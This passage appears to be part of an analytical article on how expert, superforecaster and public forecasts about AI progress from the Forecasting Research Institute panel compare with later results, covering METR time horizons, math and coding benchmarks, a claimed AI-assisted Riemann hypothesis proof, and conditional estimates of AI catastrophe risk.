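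The institute revised the paper and its public announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't give the probability readers probably wanted.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly argues that the institute's blog summary of a later survey lost the nuance of the full report. That survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment manages a pool of superforecasters, so it has a stake in the subject.

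### Forecasts that events overtook

The spring survey also asked about the task time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this task length to an AI's chance of success. The horizon at 80% success is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

The longest horizon on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already roughly what the panel forecast for December.

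Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded several of the panel's forecasts, including his own as a member. In October he judged that his forecast of six hours, nearly double the panel's medians, was on track for the end of the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published new METR results on 20 November and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR has added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The December figure will therefore depend partly on which set of tasks the institute uses.

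The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings. At the recent pace in METR's data, one doubling every four months, that would take less than six months from May 2026. At half that pace, AI would still reach eight hours in the spring of 2027.

AI progress overtook the coding forecasts even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score represented only five of 15 problems, and that other models together had already solved three. The jump is less dramatic in that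 light, but the forecast was still years too late.

Todd found other forecasts that were also too low. The median expert had expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July.

The panel's forecasts have shifted a little in response. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

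### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, one of the mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2040 ranging from 30% to 81%.

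It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

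MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The question requires only substantial assistance, so Claude did not have to work alone. One forecaster noted that the detailed criteria require a contribution "likely not producible without AI". A crucial step in a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years is a strong candidate for such a contribution.

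The date is easier to dispute. Many panellists with low forecasts cited a Clay rule that the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published. If a solution is enough, the answer to the 2027 question is already yes, and a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.9² = 0.81. If the prize itself were necessary, the answer for 2027 would be no, and the same forecast would score 0.1² = 0.01. The fair score seems to be 0.81, because the question is about solving a problem and doesn't mention winning the prize.

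Other forecasters also thought such a result was unlikely soon. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also reports that the median forecast in the 2024 survey of AI researchers was about 2054. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

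AI's performance in mathematics now looks like the rapid scenario, but its performance in other work doesn't. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this unevenness lasts until 2030, panellists will have to vote on a very mixed record.

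### Two speeds and two levels of risk

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI catastrophe would be if progress up to 2030 were slow, and how likely if it were rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is well short of extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts.

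| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The panel gave figures without any condition too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts them at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the future held only the slow and rapid scenarios, we could work out how much weight the panel gives to rapid progress:

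The 2030 figures give (0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 24%, and the 2050 figures give (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25%.

The two agree surprisingly well, considering that the calculation leaves out moderate progress and treats medians as if they were averages.

With a quarter of the weight on rapid progress, the risk by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. In 2030 the panel will know roughly which scenario it is in, and the estimate should move towards 2% or 10%. Learning the scenario would remove about 8% of the uncertainty, by the entropy formula from the 2023 study of cruxes. In that study, the concerned group's best question due by 2030 removed 2.4%. The pace of progress therefore seems to be a fairly good crux for this panel, though the comparison is loose because the 2023 study was about existential catastrophe.

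It still won't test the 2% or the 10%. One will become irrelevant in 2030, unscored, and the other will stay open for seventy more years. If one person thinks rapid progress brings a 30% risk and another thinks it brings 1%, seeing rapid progress wouldn't require either to change their mind.

The panel's misses on benchmarks and mathematics are also a reason to put more weight on rapid progress, but not to change the 10% risk of catastrophe assigned to that scenario. Doubling the weight on rapid progress to 50% would raise the overall risk by 2100 from 4% to 6%.

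The fivefold gap also doesn't measure how much risk a slowdown would remove. Alexander compares the problem to an election. If the economy does badly after one party wins, the party may have caused it, or the bad economy may be why the party won. Likewise, AI might advance rapidly because governments chose not to regulate it, and the lack of regulation, rather than the speed, could raise the risk. Many panellists did make the causal argument that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but the percentages alone can't show how much of the gap this explains.

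### Conditional forecasts with earlier dates

Some of the panel's other conditional forecasts can be checked much sooner. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The corresponding figures are $35 billion and $50 billion for 2028, and $46 billion and $70 billion for 2031. If progress is rapid and losses in 2031 are near $46 billion, the panel will have overestimated how much rapid progress adds to these losses.

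The next survey applied the same scenarios to benefits. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Panellists therefore see benefits as well as danger in faster progress, and statistics on these diseases will show before 2050 which forecast deaths are following.

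The institute has also begun asking AI models for such forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard, updated every week, with the models' forecasts of how the risks change if AI advances faster or slower than expected. Models can answer far more questions than people, who get tired. But Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

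### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If it happens, experts think there is a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

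This forecast of an event that kills more than 50 people could come true within a few years, but that would barely raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The panel gives the first a 62% chance by 2050 and the second a 2% chance. Any such catastrophe also kills more than 50 people, so if an event that deadly happens by 2050, the chance of the catastrophe by then rises only from 2% to 2 / 62 ≈ 3%. Reaching 2050 without any such event would be more informative, because it would rule out a catastrophe by that date.

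People may also disagree about what "AI-driven" means. Panellists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If an air strike killed 50 people after software helped choose the target, somebody would have to decide whether the AI drove the event or only assisted.

The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the suspension didn't count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.
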